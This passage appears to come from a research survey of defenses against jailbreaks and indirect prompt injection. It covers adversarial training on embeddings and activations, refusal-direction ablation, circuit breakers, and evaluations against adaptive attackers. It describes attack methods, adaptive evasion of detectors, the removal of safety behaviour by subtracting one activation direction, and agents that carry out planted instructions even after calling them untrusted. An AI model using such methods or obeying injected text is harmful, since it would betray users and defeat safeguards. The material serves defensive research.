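*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) tests *unlearning*, which trains a model to make harmful answers very unlikely. On harmful questions outside the training set, direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG attacks and two other kinds of attack each succeeded at most 5% of the time against two models trained this way. PAIR attacks succeeded more often, at rates of 26% and 15%. *SafeLLM* (2025) also reports that unlearning resists unseen attacks better than standard fine-tuning does.

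*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built without any jailbreak examples. The detector measures how close a prompt stays to a set of harmless reference prompts as it passes through the model's layers. Ordinary prompts stay close throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move toward harmless ones in later layers. On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

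### Fixed prompts and live attackers

Most of these results come from static attacks. Jiang and colleagues wrote their test prompts in advance, and the past-tense attack makes repeated attempts without adjusting for earlier failures.

A defense can do very badly against an attacker who adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues adapted the GCG attack to defeat HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that checks whether a model's internal activations on a prompt resemble those of a refusal. With the detector set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the adapted attack both jailbroke Vicuna and escaped detection 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own detector still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it.

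AttentionSwitch also lost some of its advantage when attacks could adapt to it. Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with the version trained only on plain requests. The average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models. About 18% of PAIR prompts got past the defense when PAIR could respond to the defended model's answers, compared with about 6% of the static PAIR prompts, which seem to come from attacks on the undefended models.

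## Can changes to a model's internal activations stand in for attacks in words?

To train a language model on jailbreaks the way Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers, a defender has to keep finding new attacks on the model during training. This is slow when the attacks are written in words.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and the numbers each layer produces are its activations. An attacker who types can choose only whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and no way to move gradually from one string to another. GCG uses gradients to guess which swaps might help, but it has to run the model on many candidates to find out. Training R2D2, the GCG-trained model that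 failed against past-tense rewording, took 2,565 runs of the model and 5 gradient calculations per attack, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024).

Embeddings and activations can change by any amount, so a search for an attack can follow the gradient directly, as it does with pixels, and finish in about 10 steps. The search produces altered embeddings or activations instead of a prompt. These alterations are a good stand-in for attacks in words only if very different prompts cause failure through similar changes inside the model. If they do, a model that behaves well despite those changes should also resist prompts that nobody has written yet.

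### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a model in two at a chosen layer. The first part, *f*, turns an input into activations, and the second, *g*, turns the activations into an answer. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

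This is the usual adversarial training formula, except that the change δ applies to the activations instead of the input. Casper and colleagues use these edits to imitate the effects of inputs that the defender hasn't thought of. They don't expect real attackers to edit activations.

They tested the method on unfamiliar attacks and on backdoors, which are hidden rules that someone plants through the training data. For example, a backdoored classifier might give the same wrong label to every picture that contains a certain patch, called the trigger. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it further on clean data while either attacking its inputs, attacking its activations or adding random noise to its activations. This further training never included the triggers.

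For image classification, they used 18 held-out attacks from a larger version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. They plotted robustness against ordinary accuracy for many versions of the classifier and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area 68% more than pixel training, both for held-out attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Pixel training made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the held-out attacks.

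The advantage was much smaller for text. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the area about 1% more than training against attacks on word embeddings did, both for human-written attacks and for backdoors. The text-generation test used training to make Llama 2 7B forget undesirable text and eight backdoors, which were keywords that triggered nonsense. Latent training removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did with one dataset and worse with another. All three methods strengthened the backdoors at some settings.

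Casper and colleagues tried attacking several layers and chose one by comparing ordinary performance and robustness. A defender can't measure robustness to an unknown attack, so they might choose a worse layer. Casper and colleagues also didn't test jailbreaks.

Later versions for language models give the search a target. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a search for changes that make a particular harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely. The search changes the embeddings and the activations at three deeper layers.

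### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues attack only the embeddings. For each harmful request *x*, the search shifts every token's embedding slightly, by amounts δ that make a chosen harmful answer *ŷ* more likely. The model then trains on two losses, one for robustness and one for usefulness:

$$\underbrace{-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{robustness}}\qquad \underbrace{-\log p(y'\mid x')}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

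Lowering the first loss makes the refusal *y* more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The second loss trains the model to give helpful answers *y′* to ordinary requests *x′*, so it doesn't learn to refuse everything. R2D2's training took at least 299 times as much computation as this training.

The protection carried over to attacks in words, though unevenly. On Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts through many small changes, fell from 65% to 0%. But PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. A variant of the method, which trains the model to favor the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original model does, lowered PAIR's rate to 7.5%. Training Gemma with this variant but without the embedding attacks didn't improve robustness, so the gains depended on those attacks.

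Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resist embedding attacks and how well they resist GCG. They conclude that resistance to embedding attacks can serve as a proxy for resistance to GCG. But judging by their significance figure, they tested only about four versions, all from the same base model and the same kind of training, so the correlation may not hold for other defenses.

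Their models also learned the grammar of the training requests, most of which were commands. The models refused a harmful command but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. Small changes to a model's activations on a command apparently don't prepare it for a different sentence structure.

### Removing the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that different jailbreaks work in a similar way. Yu and colleagues built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Yu's team finds this direction by averaging the activations at the end of many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones.

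They then examined successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. On average, each kind moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction and toward those of harmless requests. When the team reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. So all four kinds depended on weakening the same component, even though they look nothing alike.

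Yu and colleagues' defense removes the refusal direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to recognize harmful requests from other evidence. The defense only has to re-estimate the direction every four training steps and doesn't need a search.

The table compares several defenses on Llama 3 8B. The last four columns give attack success rates in percent.

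| Training | What the stand-in changes | Model runs per example | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | – | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Refusals only | Nothing | 1 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | Words | 2,566 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 43.9 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embeddings | 11 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
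| Latent, with a target | Activations | 11 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Refusal direction | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 |

All three internal stand-ins protected the model from GCG better than R2D2 did, even though R2D2 trains on GCG attacks themselves. This may be because R2D2 saves time by updating its attacks only occasionally, so the model often trains on attacks that no longer work well. The latent model came from another team with its own training data, so small differences between it and the others mean little.

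Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. When they took the direction from one of the last few layers, removing it did more damage than removing almost any of 99 random directions. But beating random directions is weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions. A gradient search would be a much harder test.

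The defense still failed against some GCG strings that pushed the model into Italian or an informal English dialect. The team had estimated the refusal direction from standard English instructions and suggests using more varied instructions.

### Circuit breakers

A defender can also leave out the attack and train on harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that a model has to pass through similar internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. They train the model to leave those states, using the loss

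$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}},\,h_{\text{new}})\big).$$

Here *h*ₒₗ𝒹 is the original model's activations on harmful text, and *h*ₙₑ𝓌 is the new model's activations on the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training turns the new activations away from the old ones. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. If a jailbreak then gets the model to start a harmful answer, the model should be unable to continue it coherently.

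On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate over nine attacks and plain harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. GCG succeeded slightly less often against R2D2 (7.8%) than against circuit breakers (11.2%). But when the attacker supplied the beginning of the model's answer, the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time against R2D2 and 4.9% against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers barely reduced the model's general ability.

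Zou and colleagues chose their settings using static attacks from a validation set, so they did use some attacks in developing the method. In their tests, attacks on the embeddings succeeded at most 15.7% of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later raised that rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack.

### Training on shorter suffixes

Defenders who train on actual text can save time by using shorter attacks. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request. They conclude that the string length needed in training grows only with the square root of the attacker's string length.

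Their proof concerns a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds some number of extra examples, *M*, and shifts each by a limited amount. After training against *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ such examples, the upper bound on the model's error under attack contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4 .$$

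If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same. The result describes only how the two lengths grow together, so it doesn't mean that training on 11-token attacks is enough to stop a 120-token attack.

Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack was also GCG, its success rate correlated above 0.7 with √*M*ₜₑₛₜ/*M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ on every model. This is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact square root, since success would also tend to rise with the plain ratio of the two lengths. Training on 20 tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. That training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for 50 tokens.

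The relation was less reliable for other suffix attacks. On Llama 3 8B, none of the other four showed a significant correlation, partly because training had already reduced some of their success rates to near zero. Training on longer suffixes also did little to protect against PAIR, which doesn't use a suffix. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. A short suffix can therefore stand in for a longer one in training, but lengthening it doesn't improve protection against a different kind of attack.

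### Changes that match no prompt

Casper and colleagues point out that some internal states can't result from any input, just as some rows of PDF features match no possible file. Training on these states may help if real but unknown attacks produce similar ones, but it can also make the model less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with larger embedding shifts made Gemma more robust but lowered its scores on general knowledge questions.

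Their embedding attacks also don't cover most attacks in words. They shift each embedding by at most a tenth of its typical size, which is probably too little to turn one word into another, and they never add tokens as GCG does. So the containment argument can't explain why the training helped against GCG. Dai and colleagues' second bound is a better explanation, because it only requires each real attack to resemble some stand-in attack in the model's features.

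### Prompts that work in other ways

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, observe that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of what people might write. To fix this, they generate more varied prompts with a diffusion language model and attack the embeddings of those prompts.

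Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, blame the internal attacks instead. Most of these attacks push the model toward a fixed harmful answer or remove its tendency to refuse. Real jailbreaks also lead models to answer in code, in another language or in character.

Chen and colleagues search for 64 changes at once. They add each change to the activations at layer 10 and record the average shift it causes at layer 20. The search maximizes the nuclear norm of these shifts, a measure that is large when the shifts are both big and different from one another. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. The search doesn't need an example of a harmful answer.

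The table gives the results on Qwen2.5 7B. The attack columns show the average harmfulness of the answers, from 0 to 100. TAP is an automated search related to PAIR, and CodeChameleon disguises a request as an encrypted coding task.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Other languages | CodeChameleon | Harmless look-alikes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
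| Latent, with a target | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 6.2 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

The three earlier methods greatly reduced harm from GCG but hardly reduced harm from CodeChameleon. More varied internal changes fixed this, but more varied prompts didn't. Some of the 64 changes made the model answer in code, which may be why the method helped so much against CodeChameleon.

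Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity because the 64 most dissimilar changes out of 512 protected the model as well as all 512 did, and better than one change with a fixed target. But they didn't compare these with 64 similar changes, so part of the benefit could come from using many changes or from dropping the fixed target. They also acknowledge that adding a fixed change to the activations reaches only states near the model's usual ones, and that real jailbreaks may do something more complicated.

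### Activation consistency training

Another approach uses real jailbreak prompts but trains on the activations they produce. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. The model learns to have the same activations for the jailbreak as it originally had for the plain request, which it already refuses. The loss is

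$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(\text{jailbreak})-h_{\text{original},\ell,t}(\text{plain request})\big\|^2\Big],$$

averaged over all layers *ℓ* and over the tokens *t* that both prompts share at the end.

They first checked the idea on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They copied the activations from a plain question into Gemma 2 2B while it processed a version of the question that suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

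The method did less well on jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training, but only 5.7% of the time after training the model to write the same response to both prompts. Activation training preserved more helpfulness, with the model answering 88.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 75.5% after the other training.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) got nearly the opposite result on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each model on about 100 pairs of prompts and matched activations at only about six tokens, mostly the markers between the user's message and the model's reply. After training, static jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five models.

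They also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning against each defended model. It succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models but almost never against three of the five models with activation training. Response training held up less reliably. The attacker started from examples in the style of PAIR, which also supplied the training jailbreaks, so this test shows more about attackers that adapt a familiar kind of attack than about new kinds. Results on prompt injection were less consistent, and neither method protected Gemma 4 from the trained attacker.

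One likely reason these results differ from Irpan and colleagues' is that response training must teach a reasoning model to imitate long chains of reasoning. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the defended model's reasoning with reasoning that favored compliance. Models with response training often complied, while those with activation training still refused. Activation training seems to settle the decision to comply or refuse before the reasoning begins.

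On Qwen3 8B, much of this defense lay along a single direction in the activations. Adding the direction to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. Anyone with access to the model's weights could therefore remove much of the protection. An attacker limited to words would need a prompt with the same effect. Shah and colleagues didn't test attacks that use the model's gradients to search for such a prompt.

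## Does training on templated prompt injections protect AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account, and it reads a lot of text that its user didn't write. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in that text, for example in a web page or an incoming email, to try to make the agent follow them. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task. Refusing the task would fail an honest user, whereas refusing is usually the right response to a jailbreak, because there the user is the attacker.

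*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a defense by three rates: how often the injected task succeeds, how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it does so without an attack.

Injections also have more varied aims than jailbreaks. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreaks usually seek answers that break a safety policy, while an injection can ask the model to do anything, such as recommend a different product. Training on harmful content alone, as Obidov and colleagues do for jailbreaks, is therefore not enough against injections. The same request can be fine from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page, so the model has to learn whose instructions to follow.

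### Pasting one task into another

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, three related defenses from 2025, teach this with very simple stand-in attacks. All three put the user's instruction and the outside data in separate, marked fields, and the surrounding software stops the data from forging the markers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe how Meta-SecAlign makes its training data:

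1. Take an ordinary training example that has an instruction and some data, such as a request to summarize an article and the article itself.
2. Pick another example at random and paste its instruction into the article, at the beginning or the end, using a fixed template.
3. Run the undefended model on the original example without the injection. Its answer is the desirable response.
4. Run the undefended model on the pasted task alone. Its answer is the undesirable response.

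StruQ trains the model only to give the correct response. SecAlign also trains it to prefer that response over one that follows the injected instruction. Meta-SecAlign adds two changes: it places the injection at a random position and trains on answers the model generated itself. None of the three methods requires a search for attacks or a working agent.

Meta-SecAlign training works well against other templates. SEP is a set of tests in which the data contains an unrelated instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of six templates succeeded in 98.1% of SEP cases before training and in 1.8% afterward. But three adaptive attacks still succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases.

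An outside test found a smaller gap between templated and adaptive attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested SecAlign++, a defense from the same family, on 13 datasets. A templated attack succeeded 7% of the time and an adaptive one 21%, compared with 72% and 99% without a defense. The adaptive attacker was a small model with ten rewriting strategies, which probably explains much of the difference from the other adaptive results. Performance on clean data fell from 74% to 58% with the defense, although part of that drop may come from comparing different base models.

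### Many strings, few strategies

He et al. argue that existing defenses learn what injections look like. An attacker can then keep the same goal but change the wording, for example by rewriting a command as a statement.

Training on attacks from an adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily protect a model from unseen attacks. He et al. tested this with RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when an injection works. RL-Hammer gets no extra reward for finding new wordings once one works, and its attacks clustered around two templates. After a Qwen3-4B model trained on them, the success rate of an unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

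That rise is for one family only. The average over five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall. However, those five families appear to include the two templates the attacker had settled on, so some of the improvement may not be transfer. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

Their own defense, RETA, gives the attacker an extra reward for using unfamiliar strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection in words. An algorithm then condenses the descriptions of earlier successful attacks into a short list of basic strategies, much like Dabas and colleagues' catalog of jailbreak skills. For each new injection, a judge model gives a score *s* from 1 to 5 for how fully the list explains it, and the attacker receives

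$$r_{\text{diversity}} = 1-\frac{s-1}{4}.$$

A completely familiar strategy scores 0 and a completely new one scores 1. Every 50 training steps, the list is rebuilt to include successful strategies it had covered poorly, so repeating them no longer scores well.

The direct evidence for the diversity reward is modest. He and colleagues trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on one held-out family of attacks. Without the reward, the held-out attacks succeeded 20% of the time against the defender from the first phase and 25% against the defender from the last. With the reward, their success rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trend is much better with the reward, but the final success rates differ by only five percentage points.

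### Checking each action against the user's request

RETA also has the defending model write out its reasoning before each tool call. The model should point out anything in the latest data meant to redirect it and confirm that its next action follows from the user's request alone. The attacker can't change that request by rewording the injection.

Adding this reasoning to the model from the RL-Hammer experiment lowered the average success rate of the held-out attack families from 19.6% to 4.2%. The success rate of a genetic search, which breeds new injections from the best earlier ones, fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. The full method then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for resisting the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly.

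He and colleagues trained RETA on shopping, coding and everyday tasks and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle jobs such as banking and travel. Six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and none succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. The averages for Meta-SecAlign were 12.5% and 5.0%, respectively.

These tests used only 40 cases per model, so 7.5% means three successes, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The attackers also seem fairly weak. On average, they succeeded against the undefended models only 32.1% and 14.2% of the time, even though He and colleagues had chosen cases in which those models were vulnerable.

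Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B also completed fewer user tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with Meta-SecAlign (69.2%). With RETA, the model sometimes refused to use data the task required. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, it correctly described the injected task as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

To see which parts of RETA mattered, He and colleagues ran the genetic search against partial versions and the full method. The search succeeded 50.0% of the time after training on templates, 17.5% after training on the generated attacks, and 7.5% after training with the full method. The generated attacks made better training data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from their variety. They were also chosen because they had worked on the undefended model, and no version used the same attacker without the diversity reward.

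### Stronger attacks and a different loss

Chen and colleagues search harder for a strong injection for each training example. In their search, which resembles PAIR, one language model proposes injections and another scores the defended model's responses. The search tries 8 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and the defended model trains on the best of the 240. Throughout training, the search targets the latest version of the defended model. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

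They had also tried training on attacks that alter the embeddings, which worked for Xhonneux and colleagues against jailbreaks. This was faster but didn't protect effectively against injections.

Their other change is to the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one response over another. A model's margin *m* on an input is the log-probability it gives to the desirable response minus the log-probability it gives to the undesirable one. DPO and the new loss, SecPO, both compare two margins:

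$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{ref}})\,]\big).$$

Here *m*_new is the margin of the model in training, *m*_old is the margin of the undefended model, and *x*_inj is the input with the injection. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. DPO and SecPO differ only in the reference input, *x*_ref, which is the input with the injection in DPO and the same input without the injection in SecPO.

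DPO therefore measures progress from the undefended model's behavior under attack, the behavior the defender wants to remove. Suppose the undefended model favors the correct response by 60 units of log-probability on the clean input, but favors the injected one by 40 when the injection is present. Partway through training, the new model favors the correct response by 10 despite the injection. DPO counts this as an improvement of 50, so the example now has less than 1% of its maximum influence on training. Under SecPO, the model is still 50 short of the 60-unit preference on the clean input, so the example keeps more than 99% of its influence.

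For any single example, both losses move the model in the same direction, but SecPO gives more weight to examples where the injection had most changed the undefended model's preference.

The table shows the two changes separately, with attack success rates on SEP in percent. The genetic search comes from Nasr and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of twelve defenses. TAP is another search guided by a language model, and PISmith trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The two searches had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith's attacker had 10 after training.

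| Model | Test attack | Templates, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

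In every row, training on stronger attacks cut the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed.

The larger model was trained on the injections that had worked best against the 8B model, which took much less compute than running a new search against the larger model. With DPO, this training left it quite vulnerable to the genetic search, which succeeded 60.9% of the time. With SecPO, it was nearly as resistant as the 8B model.

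The genetic search succeeded against the same 27B model in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts per case, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% for the undefended model. The training data contained no agent tasks, so the protection carried over to a new setting as well as a new search method. Every model in this comparison also received a repeat of the user's request after the outside data, so the 8.8% measures the training and the repeated request together.

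The test attacks resemble the ones used in training. TAP and the genetic search both use a language model to revise readable injections, as the training search does, and PISmith also writes in ordinary language. The tests therefore show that a model can resist far more persistent versions of a familiar kind of attack, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who works in a different way.

The defense also stopped injections in images. An attacker repeatedly revised instructions written on top of a picture, with up to 1,600 attempts. The attack never succeeded against the SecPO model for any of three goals, but it succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. This is impressive for a model trained only on text injections, though the pictures contained readable words, which made the attack much like one in text. Altering the pixels without writing anything would be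 a harder test.

### Injections close to the user's task

Meta-SecAlign picks its injected tasks at random, so they usually have nothing to do with the user's task. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a user asks a true-or-false question about whether a forecast is for sunny weather, and the injected instruction is to do a multiplication whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject 98 just because it's off topic, which doesn't help against an attacker who wants the model to answer "false" instead of "true."

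LocalAlign has a language model write an injected instruction that belongs to the same general kind of task as the user's and uses the same data, but has a different answer. For a weather forecast, the injected instruction might ask about rain. Each example takes one model call. The LocalAlign paper estimates that finding injections with GCG instead would take about 31,900 hours of processor time, more than 6,000 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

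These near misses do the same job as the harmless look-alikes in Jiang and colleagues' jailbreak data.

LocalAlign starts from a model with Meta-SecAlign training and gives more weight to examples in which the wrong answer is nearly as probable as the right one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of several templated attacks succeeded in 7% of cases against LocalAlign and 45% against Meta-SecAlign on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers. When Gong and colleagues went back from near misses to unrelated injections but kept the rest of the method, the rate was 27%, so the near misses account for about half of the improvement.

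The improvement was smaller against PISmith, an adaptive attacker. Averaged over Qasper and another set of questions, PISmith succeeded 25.5% of the time against LocalAlign, 65.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 97.0% without a defense. The improvement may have been smaller because near misses change the injected task but do little to vary its wording.

They may not be essential either. In 481 agent cases where the injected task was close to the user's, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against Chen and colleagues' 27B model and 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, which had trained on injections built from randomly chosen tasks.

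### Three strategies and three new ones

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the agent's surroundings. Language models build simulated workplaces, such as a hospital database or a hotel booking service, and find places where an attacker could write text that the agent will later read. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for completing the user's task and penalized for completing the injected one.

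Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three injection strategies and tested it on three others. The table gives percentages for the three unseen strategies.

| Training | User tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.57 | 37.19 |
| The same kind of training with no attacks | 71.98 | 28.75 |
| Three other strategies | 73.31 | 26.92 |
| All six strategies | 74.59 | 25.45 |

Training with no attacks lowered the attack success rate by more than eight points, possibly because an agent that is better at its job is harder to distract. Adding three attack strategies to the training lowered the rate by less than two points more, for a total drop of about ten. Even training on the test strategies themselves left it above 25%. The last two rows are close because neither kind of attack training helped much, so they don't show that protection against one strategy extends to another.

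The AgentDojo results are better evidence that training on attacks helps. Training without attacks lowered the attack success rate only from 29.2% to 27.1%, while training on all six attack strategies lowered it to 18.3%.

### Strength, variety and objective

Chen and colleagues improved protection by changing the training attacks while keeping the loss the same, so stronger attacks clearly help. Their search probably also made the attacks more varied, because it started over for each of about 19,000 examples and the attacker model had instructions to propose diverse injections. RL-Hammer's attacks were also effective, but they came from one attacker that had settled on two templates, and training on them gave much less protection. Training attacks apparently need to be varied as well as effective.

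Adding more templates doesn't seem to be enough either. In Mou and colleagues' test, training on six fixed strategies instead of three made little difference, even though the test used the added strategies. The studies used different models and training methods, so these comparisons are only suggestive. A cleaner experiment would be to train copies of the same model on sets of attacks that are equally successful against it but use different numbers of strategies.

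The training objective can matter as much as the training attacks. For the 27B model under genetic search, changing the loss lowered the attack success rate by 48 points, while changing the training attacks lowered it by 33. Under PISmith, changing the loss lowered it by only 5 points, while changing the training attacks lowered it by 88. Chen and colleagues didn't report how well SecPO resists these attacks after training on templates alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the new loss would work without strong training attacks.

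Chen and colleagues report something close to that test for SecOPD, another team's training method for models that reason before answering. When SecOPD used its original templated injections, PISmith succeeded 9.0% of the time and the genetic search 86.7%. Replacing the templates with Chen and colleagues' searched injections lowered these rates to 0.4% and 34.4%. With templates, the better training method therefore largely protected the model from one adaptive attacker but not the other, and a defender who tested only with PISmith would have missed this.

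### Injections with no instruction

All these methods teach a model to ignore instructions in data, but an attacker can also plant false information. Geng and colleagues added false statements to the documents that a model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defense and 58% with SecAlign++. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on three datasets, where LocalAlign lowered the attack's success rate only from 60.0% to 52.6%.

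A model trained to ignore injected commands can still be misled by false statements in documents, because those statements contain no commands and the user wants the model to rely on the documents. Training on stronger or more varied injections won't teach the model which statements are true.

Some of the attacks that still beat the SecPO model combine a command with deception by presenting an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. For example, a project file might list extra code the agent must write before the tests will pass. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one agent benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to go further, for example by planting a false bug report that leads an agent to install a malicious package without being told to.

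## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defense?

A defense can pass a held-out-family test and still fail in use, because testers and attackers choose attacks differently. Suppose a defense faces 20 attack families it never trained on, and it stops 99% of attacks from 19 of them but only 10% from the last. A tester who picks five of the 20 at random has a 75% chance of missing the last family and reporting 99%. An attacker who tries each family a few times will find it and then use only that one. Attackers can also invent a family that no tester knows about.

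Tests of language models are especially prone to this problem because many reuse published prompts. Those prompts became known because they worked on earlier models, and nobody chose them with the new defense in mind.

### Twelve defenses tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues measured the difference for twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack: gradient searches, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and an online competition with over 500 human participants. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work and didn't limit its computing budget. The table gives the highest success rate they report for an automated attack.

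| Defense | What it does | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | Over 95 |
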